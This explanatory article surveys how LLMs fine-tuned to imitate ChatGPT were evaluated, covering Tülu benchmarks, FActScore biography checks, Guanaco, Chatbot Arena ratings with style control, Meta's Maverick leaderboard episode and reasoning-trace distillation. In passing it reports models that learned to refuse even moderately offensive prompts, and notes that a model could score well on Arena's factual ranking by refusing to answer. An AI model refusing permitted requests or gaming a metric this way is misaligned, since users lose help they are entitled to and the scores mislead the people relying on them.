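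The 7B model's scores are harder to reconcile with Berkeley's results. ShareGPT training raised the model's five-example MMLU score from 33.8% to 39.5%. The same training slightly lowered the 65B model's score, from 63.3% to 62.8%. Fine-tuning may help a weak base model use what it learned in pretraining, even when the prompt contains examples, but add little to a strong one.

The larger mixture raised the 13B model's score on five-example MMLU from 46.4% to 51.9%. But training on the human mixture alone raised it to 51.2%, so the imitation data added little.

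The disagreement on GSM8K is more serious, because both groups showed the model worked examples. But the Ai2 result changed between the June and October versions. In June, ShareGPT training had raised the 13B model's score only from 14.0% to 16.0%, which is close to Berkeley's finding. It had lowered the 65B model's score from 50.5% to 42.0%, but in the October version it raised that model's score from 50.0% to 59.0%. The group used a random 200 of the 1,319 test problems, so each score has a standard error of about 3 points. Chance could explain the 13B model's small gain in June but is unlikely to explain the reversal for the 65B model. Retraining or a change in the evaluation could have caused the reversal.

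The scoring rule may also matter. Wang and colleagues took the last number in a response as the answer, so models lost no points for giving an explanation first. A stricter rule about where the answer must appear could keep a real gain from showing up in the scores.

The training differed too. Berkeley trained for one pass on about 50,000 filtered conversations and some other ChatGPT answers. The Ai2 group trained for two passes on a public copy of ShareGPT with about 169,000 conversations or pieces of conversations, which it did not filter further. If the reported average lengths are per turn, that copy contained roughly 230 million tokens, compared with Berkeley's maximum of 150 million. It also included answers from various models, so some may have come from a stronger model than the original ChatGPT. Berkeley found that more data did not help, so quantity alone is an unconvincing explanation,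 but the experiments do not separate the effects of the other differences.

Several of the remaining results match Berkeley's. The model's single-attempt programming score did not improve, and its score for answering TyDiQA questions from memory fell, as Berkeley's Natural Questions scores had. The large falls came on tests that required a short answer at once, where a habit of explaining lowers the score. Even ChatGPT scored 51.9 on TyDiQA with the passage supplied, below the untuned LLaMA-65B's 56.8, though it is unlikely to have been worse at reading.

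The Allen Institute study also tested targeted imitation on programming, which the Berkeley study had tried only for factual questions and news summaries. After training on the 20,000 Code-Alpaca examples, LLaMA-13B's single-attempt HumanEval score rose from 16.2% to 21.3%, and LLaMA-7B's from 11.0% to 16.6%. HumanEval has 164 problems, so either gain could be partly luck, but the similar result at both sizes makes a real improvement more likely.

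Training on ShareGPT made the 13B model more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test with questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers rose from 30.8% to 68.5%, while the share of informative ones fell only from 95.1% to 91.2%. This gain is compatible with the falls on factual recall, because avoiding a popular myth is a different skill from recalling an obscure fact. But it is evidence against the idea that copying ChatGPT changed only the surface of the answers.

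The models could also exaggerate the habits they copied. On prompts designed to draw out toxic statements about social groups, the ShareGPT-trained 13B model produced toxic text 2.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% before that training and 27.7% for ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues suspected that their models had learned to refuse anything even moderately offensive, whereas ChatGPT balanced refusal with helpfulness.

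The Allen Institute researchers argued in reply to the Berkeley study that imitation data could bring significant improvements if it covered enough skills and domains. The programming results support this, but the mathematics results support it less well, since the 13B model scored 38.5% on GSM8K after training on the human mixture and 40.5% with the imitation data added. For that test, having worked solutions in the training data seems to matter more than whether a proprietary model wrote them.

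### What "87% of ChatGPT" means

The published abstract of Wang and colleagues states that the best model in any given evaluation reaches on average 87% of ChatGPT's performance. To calculate such a figure, one takes the highest-scoring open model on each evaluation, divides its score by ChatGPT's, and averages the ratios. The "best model" can therefore change from row to row:

| Evaluation | Best fine-tuned model | Its score | ChatGPT | Ratio |
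|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | ShareGPT 65B | 61.3 | 67.9 | 90% |
| GSM8K | Human mixture 65B | 60.0 | 76.0 | 79% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | ShareGPT 65B | 55.8 | 66.1 | 84% |
| TyDiQA | Tülu 13B on LLaMA-2 | 58.8 | 51.9 | 113% |
| HumanEval, ten attempts | ShareGPT 65B | 56.2 | 88.4 | 64% |
| GPT-4's preference | ShareGPT 65B | 73.6 | 83.6 | 88% |

These ratios average 86%, close to the published figure, but no single model reached that average. The 65B Tülu averages 81% by the same calculation. TyDiQA also raises the average considerably, because ChatGPT's low score on it produces a ratio above 100%. Without TyDiQA, the best models' ratios average 81%.

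Like Vicuna's "90%", the figure includes abilities the base model had before fine-tuning. The untuned LLaMA-65B had 86% of ChatGPT's MMLU score. ShareGPT training raised that to 90%, which closed 28% of the gap. On BIG-Bench Hard, the untuned model scored 58.1, higher than any of the fine-tuned models.

The study also gave better evidence than Berkeley's for the importance of the base model. Berkeley had mostly compared models of different sizes, while Ai2 fine-tuned three base models of nearly equal size on the same larger mixture. OPT had originally been trained on 180 billion tokens, Pythia on 300 billion and LLaMA-7B on a trillion. After fine-tuning, LLaMA scored 44.8% on MMLU, compared with 34.8% for Pythia and 32.6% for OPT. GPT-4 rated LLaMA's answers above text-davinci-003's on 48.6% of instructions, compared with 23.5% for Pythia and 25.9% for OPT. Fine-tuning on the same examples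 of style was therefore not enough to produce the same ratings.

Replacing LLaMA-13B with LLaMA-2-13B, while keeping the same data mixture, raised Tülu's GSM8K score from 40.5% to 53.0%. In December 2023, *Camels in a changing climate* (Ivison, 2023) presented Tülu 2 as an open equivalent of ChatGPT. By then the group had changed the datasets and training methods as well as the base models.

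## FActScore: counting false statements in biographies

Berkeley's factual test could penalise a model just for giving chatty answers. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, introduced a test that avoids this problem. A model writes a biography, and its score is the share of the biography's statements that Wikipedia supports. The imitation models scored far below ChatGPT.

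### From a biography to a percentage

The test has four steps:

1. The tester asks a model to "Tell me a bio of" a named person. Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from four world regions and five levels of fame.
2. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 splits the biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information. Human annotators correct the list.
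3. A fact-checker compares each fact with English Wikipedia and labels it supported, not supported or irrelevant.
4. The biography's score is the number of supported facts divided by the number of all facts. The model's FActScore is the average over the biographies it wrote, leaving out refusals.

One sentence about the performer Ylona Garcia, which named three television programmes, produced eight facts:

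| Atomic fact | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia's work includes several television programmes | supported |
| Garcia was in *ASAP* | supported |
| The full name of *ASAP* is All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party | supported |
| *ASAP* is a television programme | supported |
| Garcia was in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents* is a television programme | irrelevant |
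| Garcia was in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television programme | irrelevant |

The sentence scores 4/8, or 50%. The two irrelevant facts count against it because they describe programmes that Garcia, as far as Wikipedia shows, never appeared in. A test that passed or failed whole sentences would give this one zero, the same as a sentence with every fact wrong.

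The fact-checkers were freelancers who listed fact-checking as their expertise and had passed a two-hour qualification test. They were paid $15 to $25 an hour, and each biography cost $4 to check, which works out to roughly 10 to 16 minutes of work. The Berkeley crowdworkers had about four minutes for two answers. When two fact-checkers labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the model.

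### Two scores for ChatGPT

ChatGPT scored 58.3% based on the fact-checkers' labels. Its accuracy fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. Facts near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the beginning, so a test with only short answers can miss many of the errors that users see.

Checking thousands of biographies by hand would have been expensive, so Min and colleagues automated the work. Their software fetched five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and a language model judged whether each fact was true. They tried two main checkers. One was ChatGPT. The other was a small LLaMA model combined with a program that estimated how well the wording of each fact fitted Wikipedia, and a fact counted as supported only if both accepted it. On the 183 people, the scores compared with those from human labels as follows:

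| Author of the biographies | Human labels | ChatGPT as checker | LLaMA-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 42.5 | 47.6 | 41.1 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 65.1 | 58.7 |
| Perplexity (uses web search) | 71.5 | 72.3 | 61.6 |

As a checker, ChatGPT erred mostly by accepting unsupported facts. The LLaMA-based checker came very close for the two models without web search, but was too strict with Perplexity.

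To compare more models, the group tested biographies of 500 other people. With ChatGPT as the checker, ChatGPT's biographies scored 71.6%, 13 points above the human-labelled score for the first set of people. The checker's leniency explains about half of the difference, since it had given 65.1% on the first set. The rest appeared with the new set. The 71.6% is therefore comparable only with other models' scores from the same checker and the same 500 people.

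### Alpaca and Vicuna on 500 people

Min (2023) published these results with the test's code. The last column is a rough estimate, obtained by multiplying the number of facts by the share that ChatGPT rejected as checker:

| Model | Requests answered | Facts per biography | Score, ChatGPT as checker | Score, LLaMA-based checker | Unsupported facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.2% | 60.8 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 16 |
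| ChatGPT | 84.2% | 37.0 | 71.6 | 60.4 | 11 |
| Alpaca 65B | 100% | 17.1 | 55.6 | 46.3 | 8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 99.8% | 27.7 | 52.8 | 41.7 | 13 |
| Alpaca 13B | 100% | 16.6 | 47.7 | 40.3 | 9 |
| Vicuna 13B | 76.6% | 50.9 | 46.6 | 40.7 | 27 |
| Alpaca 7B | 100% | 17.4 | 39.7 | 36.5 | 10 |
| Vicuna 7B | 91.0% | 45.6 | 38.9 | 36.9 | 28 |

GPT-4 rated Vicuna 13B at "90%" of ChatGPT's quality, but Vicuna's FActScore was 65% of ChatGPT's. Its biographies contained nearly as many supported facts as ChatGPT's (about 24 against 26) but more than twice as many unsupported ones. Vicuna's biographies would therefore look more detailed to a reader who didn't check the facts.

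This makes the Berkeley explanation more plausible, because even in long answers the imitation models made unsupported statements at a higher rate than ChatGPT did. But no crowdworkers rated these biographies, and many of the Berkeley prompts called for few facts.

Alpaca and Vicuna had almost the same accuracy at each size, although Vicuna stated about three times as many facts. GPT-4 had preferred Vicuna to Alpaca-13B on more than 90% of LMSYS's questions. Vicuna may have deserved that preference for giving more information, but its statements were no more likely to be true than Alpaca's, at least in biographies.

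The length of Vicuna's biographies may have lowered its score by a few points. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of different lengths. Its accuracy fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500, mainly because it ran out of facts it could recall reliably. An effect of that size could hide a small advantage over Alpaca, but it would not explain why Vicuna scored 25 points below ChatGPT.

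The imitation models also seem to have picked up their refusal behavior from the models they imitated. Alpaca learned from text-davinci-003, which almost never refused a request, and Alpaca never did. Vicuna learned from ChatGPT, which refused 16% of the time, and the two Vicuna models refused 9% and 23% of the time. Refusals can raise a model's FActScore if they occur mainly when the person is obscure.

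The three Alpaca models' scores rose with the size of the base model, from 39.7% to 47.7% and 55.6%. Refusals cannot explain the increase, since all three models answered every request. This supports the Berkeley group's view that the base model matters most. The largest Alpaca model scored slightly higher than its teacher, text-davinci-003, though it stated 17 facts per biography compared with the teacher's 28.

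### The 2025 recomputation

In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) repeated the scoring with open models so that it wouldn't depend on OpenAI's. They used Olmo to split the saved biographies from ten of the models into facts, and Gemma to check the facts. The scores were much lower, at 46.5% for ChatGPT, 37.1% for Alpaca 65B, 30.0% for Alpaca 13B and 29.1% for Vicuna 7B. They did not include Vicuna 13B or Alpaca 7B. But the ten models ranked in the same order as when ChatGPT checked the facts, and the correlation with both original sets of scores was above 0.99.

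The lower scores probably come more from how Olmo split the text than from Gemma's strictness. When Gemma checked the facts that human annotators had prepared for the first 183 people, it scored ChatGPT at 60.0%, close to the human figure of 58.3%.

A correlation of 0.99 is easier to reach when the models' scores differ as widely as these did, from 9% to 50%. Small differences between models were less stable. Alpaca 13B led Vicuna 7B by 8.8 points with ChatGPT as checker, 3.4 with the LLaMA-based checker and 1.0 in the recomputation. The gap to ChatGPT was much more stable, with Alpaca 13B scoring 65% to 67% of ChatGPT's score by all three methods. Lage and Ostermann reused the old biographies, so they tested the scoring but not whether new biographies would give the same result.

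### Wikipedia as the standard

A statement that Wikipedia does not support may still be true. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 unsupported statements from ChatGPT's biographies of obscure people and confirmed three, including the title of a memoir. If the same share of every model's unsupported statements were true, the gap between ChatGPT and Vicuna 13B would shrink only from 25 points to 22.5.

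Zhao and colleagues found a larger problem with the automatic version. Three annotators with full web access checked 786 facts, and FActScore matched their majority verdict on only 70%, mainly because it checks facts against a single Wikipedia page. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly named the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but FActScore rejected this because the information was on the film's page, not Flaherty's.

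Scores can therefore change greatly with the evidence the checker uses. GPT-4o scored above 90% on the 183 people when Zhao and colleagues checked its facts against both Wikipedia and Google. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) tested the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the same people, using passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and it scored 13.3%. The difference in model size can hardly explain so large a gap. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five training methods meant to reduce false statements and found that the choice of evidence or model judge changed the scores more than any of the methods did. The percentages in the table are a poor estimate of how often a model was wrong, but a large gap between two models under the same checker is still informative.

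FActScore measures precision, the share of a model's statements that are correct. It does not measure recall, the share of important facts that the model includes. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A model can raise its precision by saying less, although the software by default penalises biographies with fewer than ten facts. Jafari and colleagues measured both precision and recall for six models on the 183 people, and all six had lower recall than precision.

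Biographies suit FActScore because they consist mostly of specific, undisputed facts, but the scores do not apply to other kinds of answers, such as programming, mathematics or advice.

### Base models on the same test

All twelve models that Min and colleagues compared had been fine-tuned. The results therefore show how far the imitation models were behind ChatGPT, but not whether imitation made them more or less accurate than their base models.

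*Self-RAG* (2023), a paper on models that look up documents, comes closest to the missing comparison. It tests its own version of Alpaca, trained on LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, on biographies and trivia questions without document search. A trivia answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere, so extra text did not lower a model's score.

| Model | Biographies (FActScore) | Trivia questions |
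|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untuned | 44.5 | 30.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca training | 45.8 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, untuned | 53.4 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca training | 50.2 | 61.3 |
| ChatGPT | 71.8 | 74.3 |

For the 7B model, Alpaca training closed 55% of the gap to ChatGPT on trivia but only 5% on biographies. The 13B model closed 64% of the gap on trivia but fell slightly further behind on biographies. Much of the trivia gain probably came from learning to answer in the expected way, since the prompts contained no solved examples. If Alpaca training had added much knowledge, the biographies should have become more accurate too.

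Another result suggests that fine-tuning may even have made biographies less accurate. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), the untuned LLaMA-65B was given a few examples in its prompt and scored 55.9% on the 183 people with the LLaMA-based checker. That is close to ChatGPT's 58.7%, though LLaMA-65B's biographies contained half as many facts. Alpaca 65B had scored 46.3% with the same checker and about as many facts as LLaMA-65B, but on the 500 other people. ChatGPT's scores on the two sets differed by less than 2 points, so the choice of people probably does not explain Alpaca's lower score. The lack of examples in Alpaca's prompt might explain it.

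In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured such a drop in biographies of the same people. The untuned Llama 2 70B, with five examples in its prompt, averaged 15.3 correct facts and 13.5 errors per biography. After fine-tuning on 3,200 answers written by people, it averaged 21.1 correct facts and 26.8 errors, and its score fell from 53.1% to 44.7%. Fine-tuning had trained the model to state more facts than it could reliably get right. Since the training answers came from people, this is a risk of fine-tuning in general, not only of imitation.

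Lin and colleagues also tested whether more accurate training answers would help. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B on biographies the untuned model had written from memory, and another on biographies it had written using retrieved documents. Using the documents raised the untuned model's score from 39.1% to 55.4%. However, the copy trained on these more accurate biographies scored 35.7%, compared with 37.9% for the other copy. The 2-point difference could be chance, but training on more accurate examples did not produce a more accurate model.

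## Guanaco and Chatbot Arena: different training data, prompts and voters

Models that weren't trained to imitate ChatGPT also received high ratings. In May 2023, a University of Washington group made Guanaco by fine-tuning LLaMA on human-written conversations, and crowdworkers preferred it to ChatGPT. Meanwhile, visitors to the Chatbot Arena website voted on several of the same models using their own prompts and ranked ChatGPT clearly ahead.

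### Guanaco, a model trained on human answers

Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues introduced Guanaco, a family of LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, in *QLoRA*. They trained it on about 9,000 examples from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection of conversations that was also part of the Allen Institute group's human mixture. Open Assistant's guidelines forbade contributors to use GPT models.

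Guanaco may still have picked up some of ChatGPT's manner. When the group asked it for the time, its reply began "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model", a stock ChatGPT phrase. But Guanaco was not an imitation model in the sense that Vicuna was.

GPT-4 gave the largest Guanaco 99.3% of ChatGPT's points on the 80 Vicuna questions. That figure is the average of 96.7% when ChatGPT's answer came first and 101.9% when Guanaco's did. The 95% interval was 4.4 points either way, or about 95% to 104%. Vicuna's score of 94.9% is at the edge of that range. However, every score in Vicuna's row of the results matches the row for Open Assistant's 33B model, which suggests a copying error.

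Guanaco's scores on MMLU, the exam questions, hardly differed from those of the untuned models:

| Size | GPT-4's score, as a share of ChatGPT's | MMLU, untuned LLaMA | MMLU, Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 87.0% | 35.1% | 36.6% |
| 13B | 90.4% | 46.9% | 46.4% |
| 33B | 97.8% | 57.8% | 57.0% |
| 65B | 99.3% | 63.4% | 62.2% |

The Guanaco models show the same pattern as the Berkeley models, though they weren't trained on ChatGPT's answers. The 7B model is the most striking case. It earned 87% of ChatGPT's points, but its MMLU score was only about half of ChatGPT's 70%, on a test where guessing gives 25%.

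Imitation data did not guarantee a high rating either. The 65B LLaMA trained on Alpaca's examples scored 62.5% on MMLU, level with Guanaco, but GPT-4 gave it only 70.7% of ChatGPT's points. The version trained on Flan V2, the collection of academic tasks with short answers, had the best MMLU score (63.9%) but earned only 48.4% of ChatGPT's points. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that a strong MMLU score does not imply strong chat performance, or vice versa. They thought results depended largely on how closely the training data resembled the test.

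So imitation was neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's ratings to exceed its measured knowledge. Guanaco and Vicuna learned from different sources, but both were trained on full, conversational answers. The Berkeley group's main finding, that copying ChatGPT did not add knowledge, still holds. But the high ratings are harder to attribute to copying ChatGPT in particular, since a general assistant's manner or real skill at following instructions would explain them equally well.

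The group also looked for Guanaco's weak points. The model knew the capital of Zambia, but when asked who sang an obscure song, it named the wrong person and gave that person's birth year with no sign of doubt. Asked to factorise 1833, it called the number prime and then gave 2 × 3² × 17, which is 306. Dettmers and colleagues also got the factorisation wrong, giving 3 × 17 × 43, which is 2,193. The right answer is 3 × 13 × 47.

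### Crowdworkers who ranked ChatGPT seventh of eight

The group also paid workers on Mechanical Turk to compare eight models on the Vicuna questions, with three workers for each pair of answers. It turned their verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%. After each match, a model's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), with K = 32 here. A model expected to score 25% therefore gains 24 points if it wins and loses 8 if it loses.

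The final ratings depend on the order of the matches, so the group repeated the calculation 10,000 times in random orders and averaged the results. When GPT-4 judged the matches, the 95% intervals were one point either way. These intervals cover only the uncertainty from match order, and the choice of 80 questions adds far more.

The workers ranked ChatGPT seventh, below every open model, with a rating of 916. Guanaco-65B had a rating of 1023, Vicuna-13B 984 and Guanaco-13B 975. Even Guanaco-7B had 1010, which gives it an expected score of 63% against ChatGPT.

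GPT-4 judged answers to the same questions and ranked Guanaco-7B last. Its ranking of the eight models agreed only moderately with the workers' (a rank correlation of 0.55), and agreement on individual questions was weaker. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25 between GPT-4 and the workers' majority vote. Among the workers it was 0.42, and lower when both models were strong. When the researchers compared Guanaco-65B with ChatGPT by hand, they disagreed with one another about many of the answers.

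Dettmers and colleagues then had GPT-4 judge the models again on 953 user messages that the Open Assistant project had set aside for testing. ChatGPT rose to second place, behind only GPT-4, even though Guanaco had been trained on conversations from the same project, which should have helped it. The researchers concluded that the Vicuna questions favoured open models. Language may account for part of the change, because the Open Assistant messages are multilingual and Vicuna was trained only on English.

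### Chatbot Arena: visitors with their own prompts

On Chatbot Arena, unpaid visitors enter prompts of their choice, receive answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one or call a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

The ratings that LMSYS published in June 2023, from 42,000 votes, convert into expected scores against GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. For Vicuna-13B, the calculation is 1 / (1 + 10^((1130 − 1061)/400)), or 40%. The table also gives the share of the gap closed, on the rating scale and on MMLU:

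| Model | Arena rating | Expected score | Gap closed, rating | MMLU | Gap closed, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, untuned | 826 | 15% | – | 47.0% | – |
| Alpaca-13B | 930 | 24% | 34% | 48.1% | 5% |
| Koala-13B | 992 | 31% | 55% | 44.7% | −10% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1061 | 40% | 77% | 52.1% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1130 | 50% | 100% | 70.0% | 100% |

None of the three imitation models matched ChatGPT. Vicuna's voter rating still closed three quarters of the gap, about the same share as GPT-4's scores had implied in March, while its MMLU score closed about a fifth. LMSYS drew on two outside projects for the MMLU test, so small differences in those scores mean little. The voters were not hard on open models in general, since they rated Vicuna-13B slightly above Google's PaLM-Chat-Bison, which scored 1038.

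Two open models appear both in the Arena and in the Guanaco study, so it is possible to see how their expected scores against ChatGPT changed with the judge and the prompts:

| Judge and prompts | Guanaco-33B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, 80 Vicuna questions | 63% | 60% |
| GPT-4, 80 Vicuna questions | 54% | 51% |
| GPT-4, 953 Open Assistant messages | 48% | 39% |
| Arena visitors, their own prompts | 41% | 40% |

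These figures are rough because each rating also reflects matches against the other models in its pool. Still, the crowdworkers favoured the open models by about 9 points more than GPT-4 did on the same questions. When GPT-4 judged both sets of prompts, Guanaco did 6 points worse and Vicuna 12 points worse on the Open Assistant messages than on the Vicuna questions. The training data stayed the same in every row, so a good part of the apparent parity came from the choice of questions and raters.

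The Arena's visitors had some advantages as judges. People who write their own prompts know what they want and may know enough about the subject to spot a mistake. The visitors also asked for things the Berkeley evaluation had left out, such as code, where LMSYS found Vicuna-13B far behind. And they could ask follow-up questions before voting, which could reveal a weakness that crowdworkers comparing single answers never saw. In LMSYS's own two-turn test, graded by GPT-4 out of ten, Koala's average fell from 6.1 on the first question to 4.6 on the second, while GPT-3.5-turbo's fell only from 8.1 to 7.8.

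### Expected scores beside the Berkeley figures

Vicuna's 40% in the Arena and the Berkeley model's 70% look like opposite results, but they count ties differently. If a model wins a share w of its comparisons and ties a share t, then

expected score = w + t/2, and equal-or-better rate = w + t.

Counting each tie as a full win instead of half a win raises the rate by half the share of votes that are ties. Vicuna's 40% would become an equal-or-better rate of 50% if a fifth of the votes were ties, or 60% if two fifths were.

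Vicuna is the closest Arena counterpart to the largest Berkeley model, since both started from LLaMA-13B and were trained mostly on ShareGPT data. Vicuna's expected score of 40% in the Arena would match the Berkeley model's equal-or-better rate of 70% only if 60% of the verdicts were ties. With 20% to 40% ties, the Berkeley rate corresponds to an expected score of 50% to 60%, which is 10 to 20 points above Vicuna's. A more exact estimate of the difference would require the Berkeley tie counts, and the Berkeley group's majority voting adds further uncertainty.

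Koala allows a more direct check, because the same model went through both kinds of test. In April, crowdworkers rated it equal to or better than ChatGPT in just over half of cases. If a little over 20% of those verdicts were ties, as in Koala's comparison with Alpaca, its expected score was about 40%, compared with 31% in the Arena. Koala's equal-or-better rate in the Arena could have been at most 62%, and only if all its points came from ties.

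The crowdworkers were therefore probably more generous than the Arena's visitors, but by much less than a direct comparison of 70% with 40% suggests.

### Adding style to the ratings

Arena voters can also be swayed by form. To estimate by how much, the site's operators changed the formula that turns votes into ratings. They had already replaced Elo's match-by-match updates in December 2023, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each model a strength β and assumes that

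P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

This is the same curve as Elo's on a different scale. A logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes at once, so the order of the matches no longer affects the result.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four measures of style to the regression: the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The formula became

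P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one measure, divided by their sum and then normalised. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020, or 0.02) than between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33). Each γ measures how much that feature helped an answer win. Because every model has its own β, the regression estimates the effect of length mainly from battles where a model wrote more or less than usual.

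Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of z is one standard deviation, as is usual after normalising, an answer longer by that amount would win about 56% of the time between two equally strong models, since σ(0.249) = 0.56. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore came from the length of the answers that contained them.

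The correction left the top model in place but moved others a long way:

| Model | Rank, all prompts | Rank, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) had already made a similar correction to a model judge's verdicts. The correction brought the verdicts closer to the Arena's ratings and made it harder for a model to raise its score by padding its answers.

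LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and more likely to be right, so the regression may attribute a win to length when it was due to the reasoning. The corrected ranking also does not directly test the Berkeley explanation, because none of the four measures captures a confident tone or a false statement.

### Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick

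When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its post, which Willison reproduced, advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. That rating was second only to that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the Maverick that people could download was a different version, and according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the Arena version.

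The site, by then called LMArena, published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and changed its policies. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025).

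In partial defence of Meta, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that no rule specifically forbade customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. But Meta had not said that the result did not apply to the model it was releasing. In a podcast interview quoted by Willison (2025), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later explained that the released version had not been tuned for the Arena, "so it's further down".

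The fall from second to 32nd shows how much a developer can gain by training for voters' tastes, even without imitating a rival. But style may not explain the whole drop, because the two versions were different models and the experimental one may also have given more useful answers.

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* let companies test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels and receive the ratings privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised this practice because a company could publish only its best result, which inflates the score even if all the variants are equally good. For example, if ten equally good variants are tested and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest rating will on average be about 8 points too high. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (2025) disputed several of the paper's figures,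 including the share of open models on the leaderboard, which it put at 40.9% rather than 8.8%.

### Style and factual accuracy in the 2026 rankings

That same April, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji counts and emotional tone to the style measures. In 2026 the site, now called Arena, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The style-controlled text ranking was the default view in October, according to *Chatbot Arena* by LLM Reference, an independent tracker. In August 2025 the site made an exception for the search ranking, where style affected votes differently, and went back to plain Bradley-Terry while it studied the difference, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

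The operators now use the same technique against other biases. In May 2026 they began counting votes from battles that interrupt an ordinary chat. They found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so they added a term to the regression for each bias.

A larger change came in July 2026, when Arena introduced a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account. For a sample of battles, software extracts the claims in both answers that can be checked on the web, and AI agents search for evidence and estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average wins the factual comparison, and a larger margin counts as a stronger win. The regression then chooses ratings that minimise

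(1 − w) × (error in predicting votes) + w × (error in predicting factual comparisons),

plus a small technical penalty. The default weight w is 25%. An answer with no checkable claims never loses the factual comparison, so a model could do well on that part by refusing to answer, and the votes have to penalise it for being unhelpful.

In 76% of the text battles, at least one answer contained a checkable claim, so factual errors can matter in many conversations that don't begin with a factual question. About 87% of the claims were true. Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between human preference and factual accuracy, and most of the models that voters liked best lost points as w increased.

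This is close to the check that Gudibande and colleagues never ran on their own 255 prompts, but it compares newer, much stronger models and relies on AI fact-checkers. A weak correlation shows that votes are a poor guide to accuracy. It doesn't show that style misled the voters, who may have cared more about other things. Arena defends the new ranking by arguing that good style deserves credit in a chat and that the real worry is style that hides errors, so it is better to look for the errors directly. As of July, visitors had to turn on the factual ranking in a menu called "Corrections".

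## Imitation since 2025: models trained on reasoning traces

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that imitation had made open models much better at mathematics, which broad imitation of ChatGPT had failed to do for LLaMA in the Berkeley study. The method was still fine-tuning on a stronger model's text, but much of that text now consisted of reasoning traces, in which a model works step by step, often over thousands of words, before stating its answer. For models trained this way, the 2023 conclusion that imitation copies style but not ability no longer holds, at least in mathematics. It is less clear whether these models can solve problems that their base models could not, and there is little sign that the training adds factual knowledge.

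### What the new training data contains

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company's own reasoning model learned to write such traces. In the main stage of training, the model attempted each problem several times, and reinforcement learning rewarded the attempts that ended in the right answer. As an early version trained, its traces grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning on problems from 2024 mathematics contests, compared with an average of 65 tokens for the answers in Alpaca's training data.

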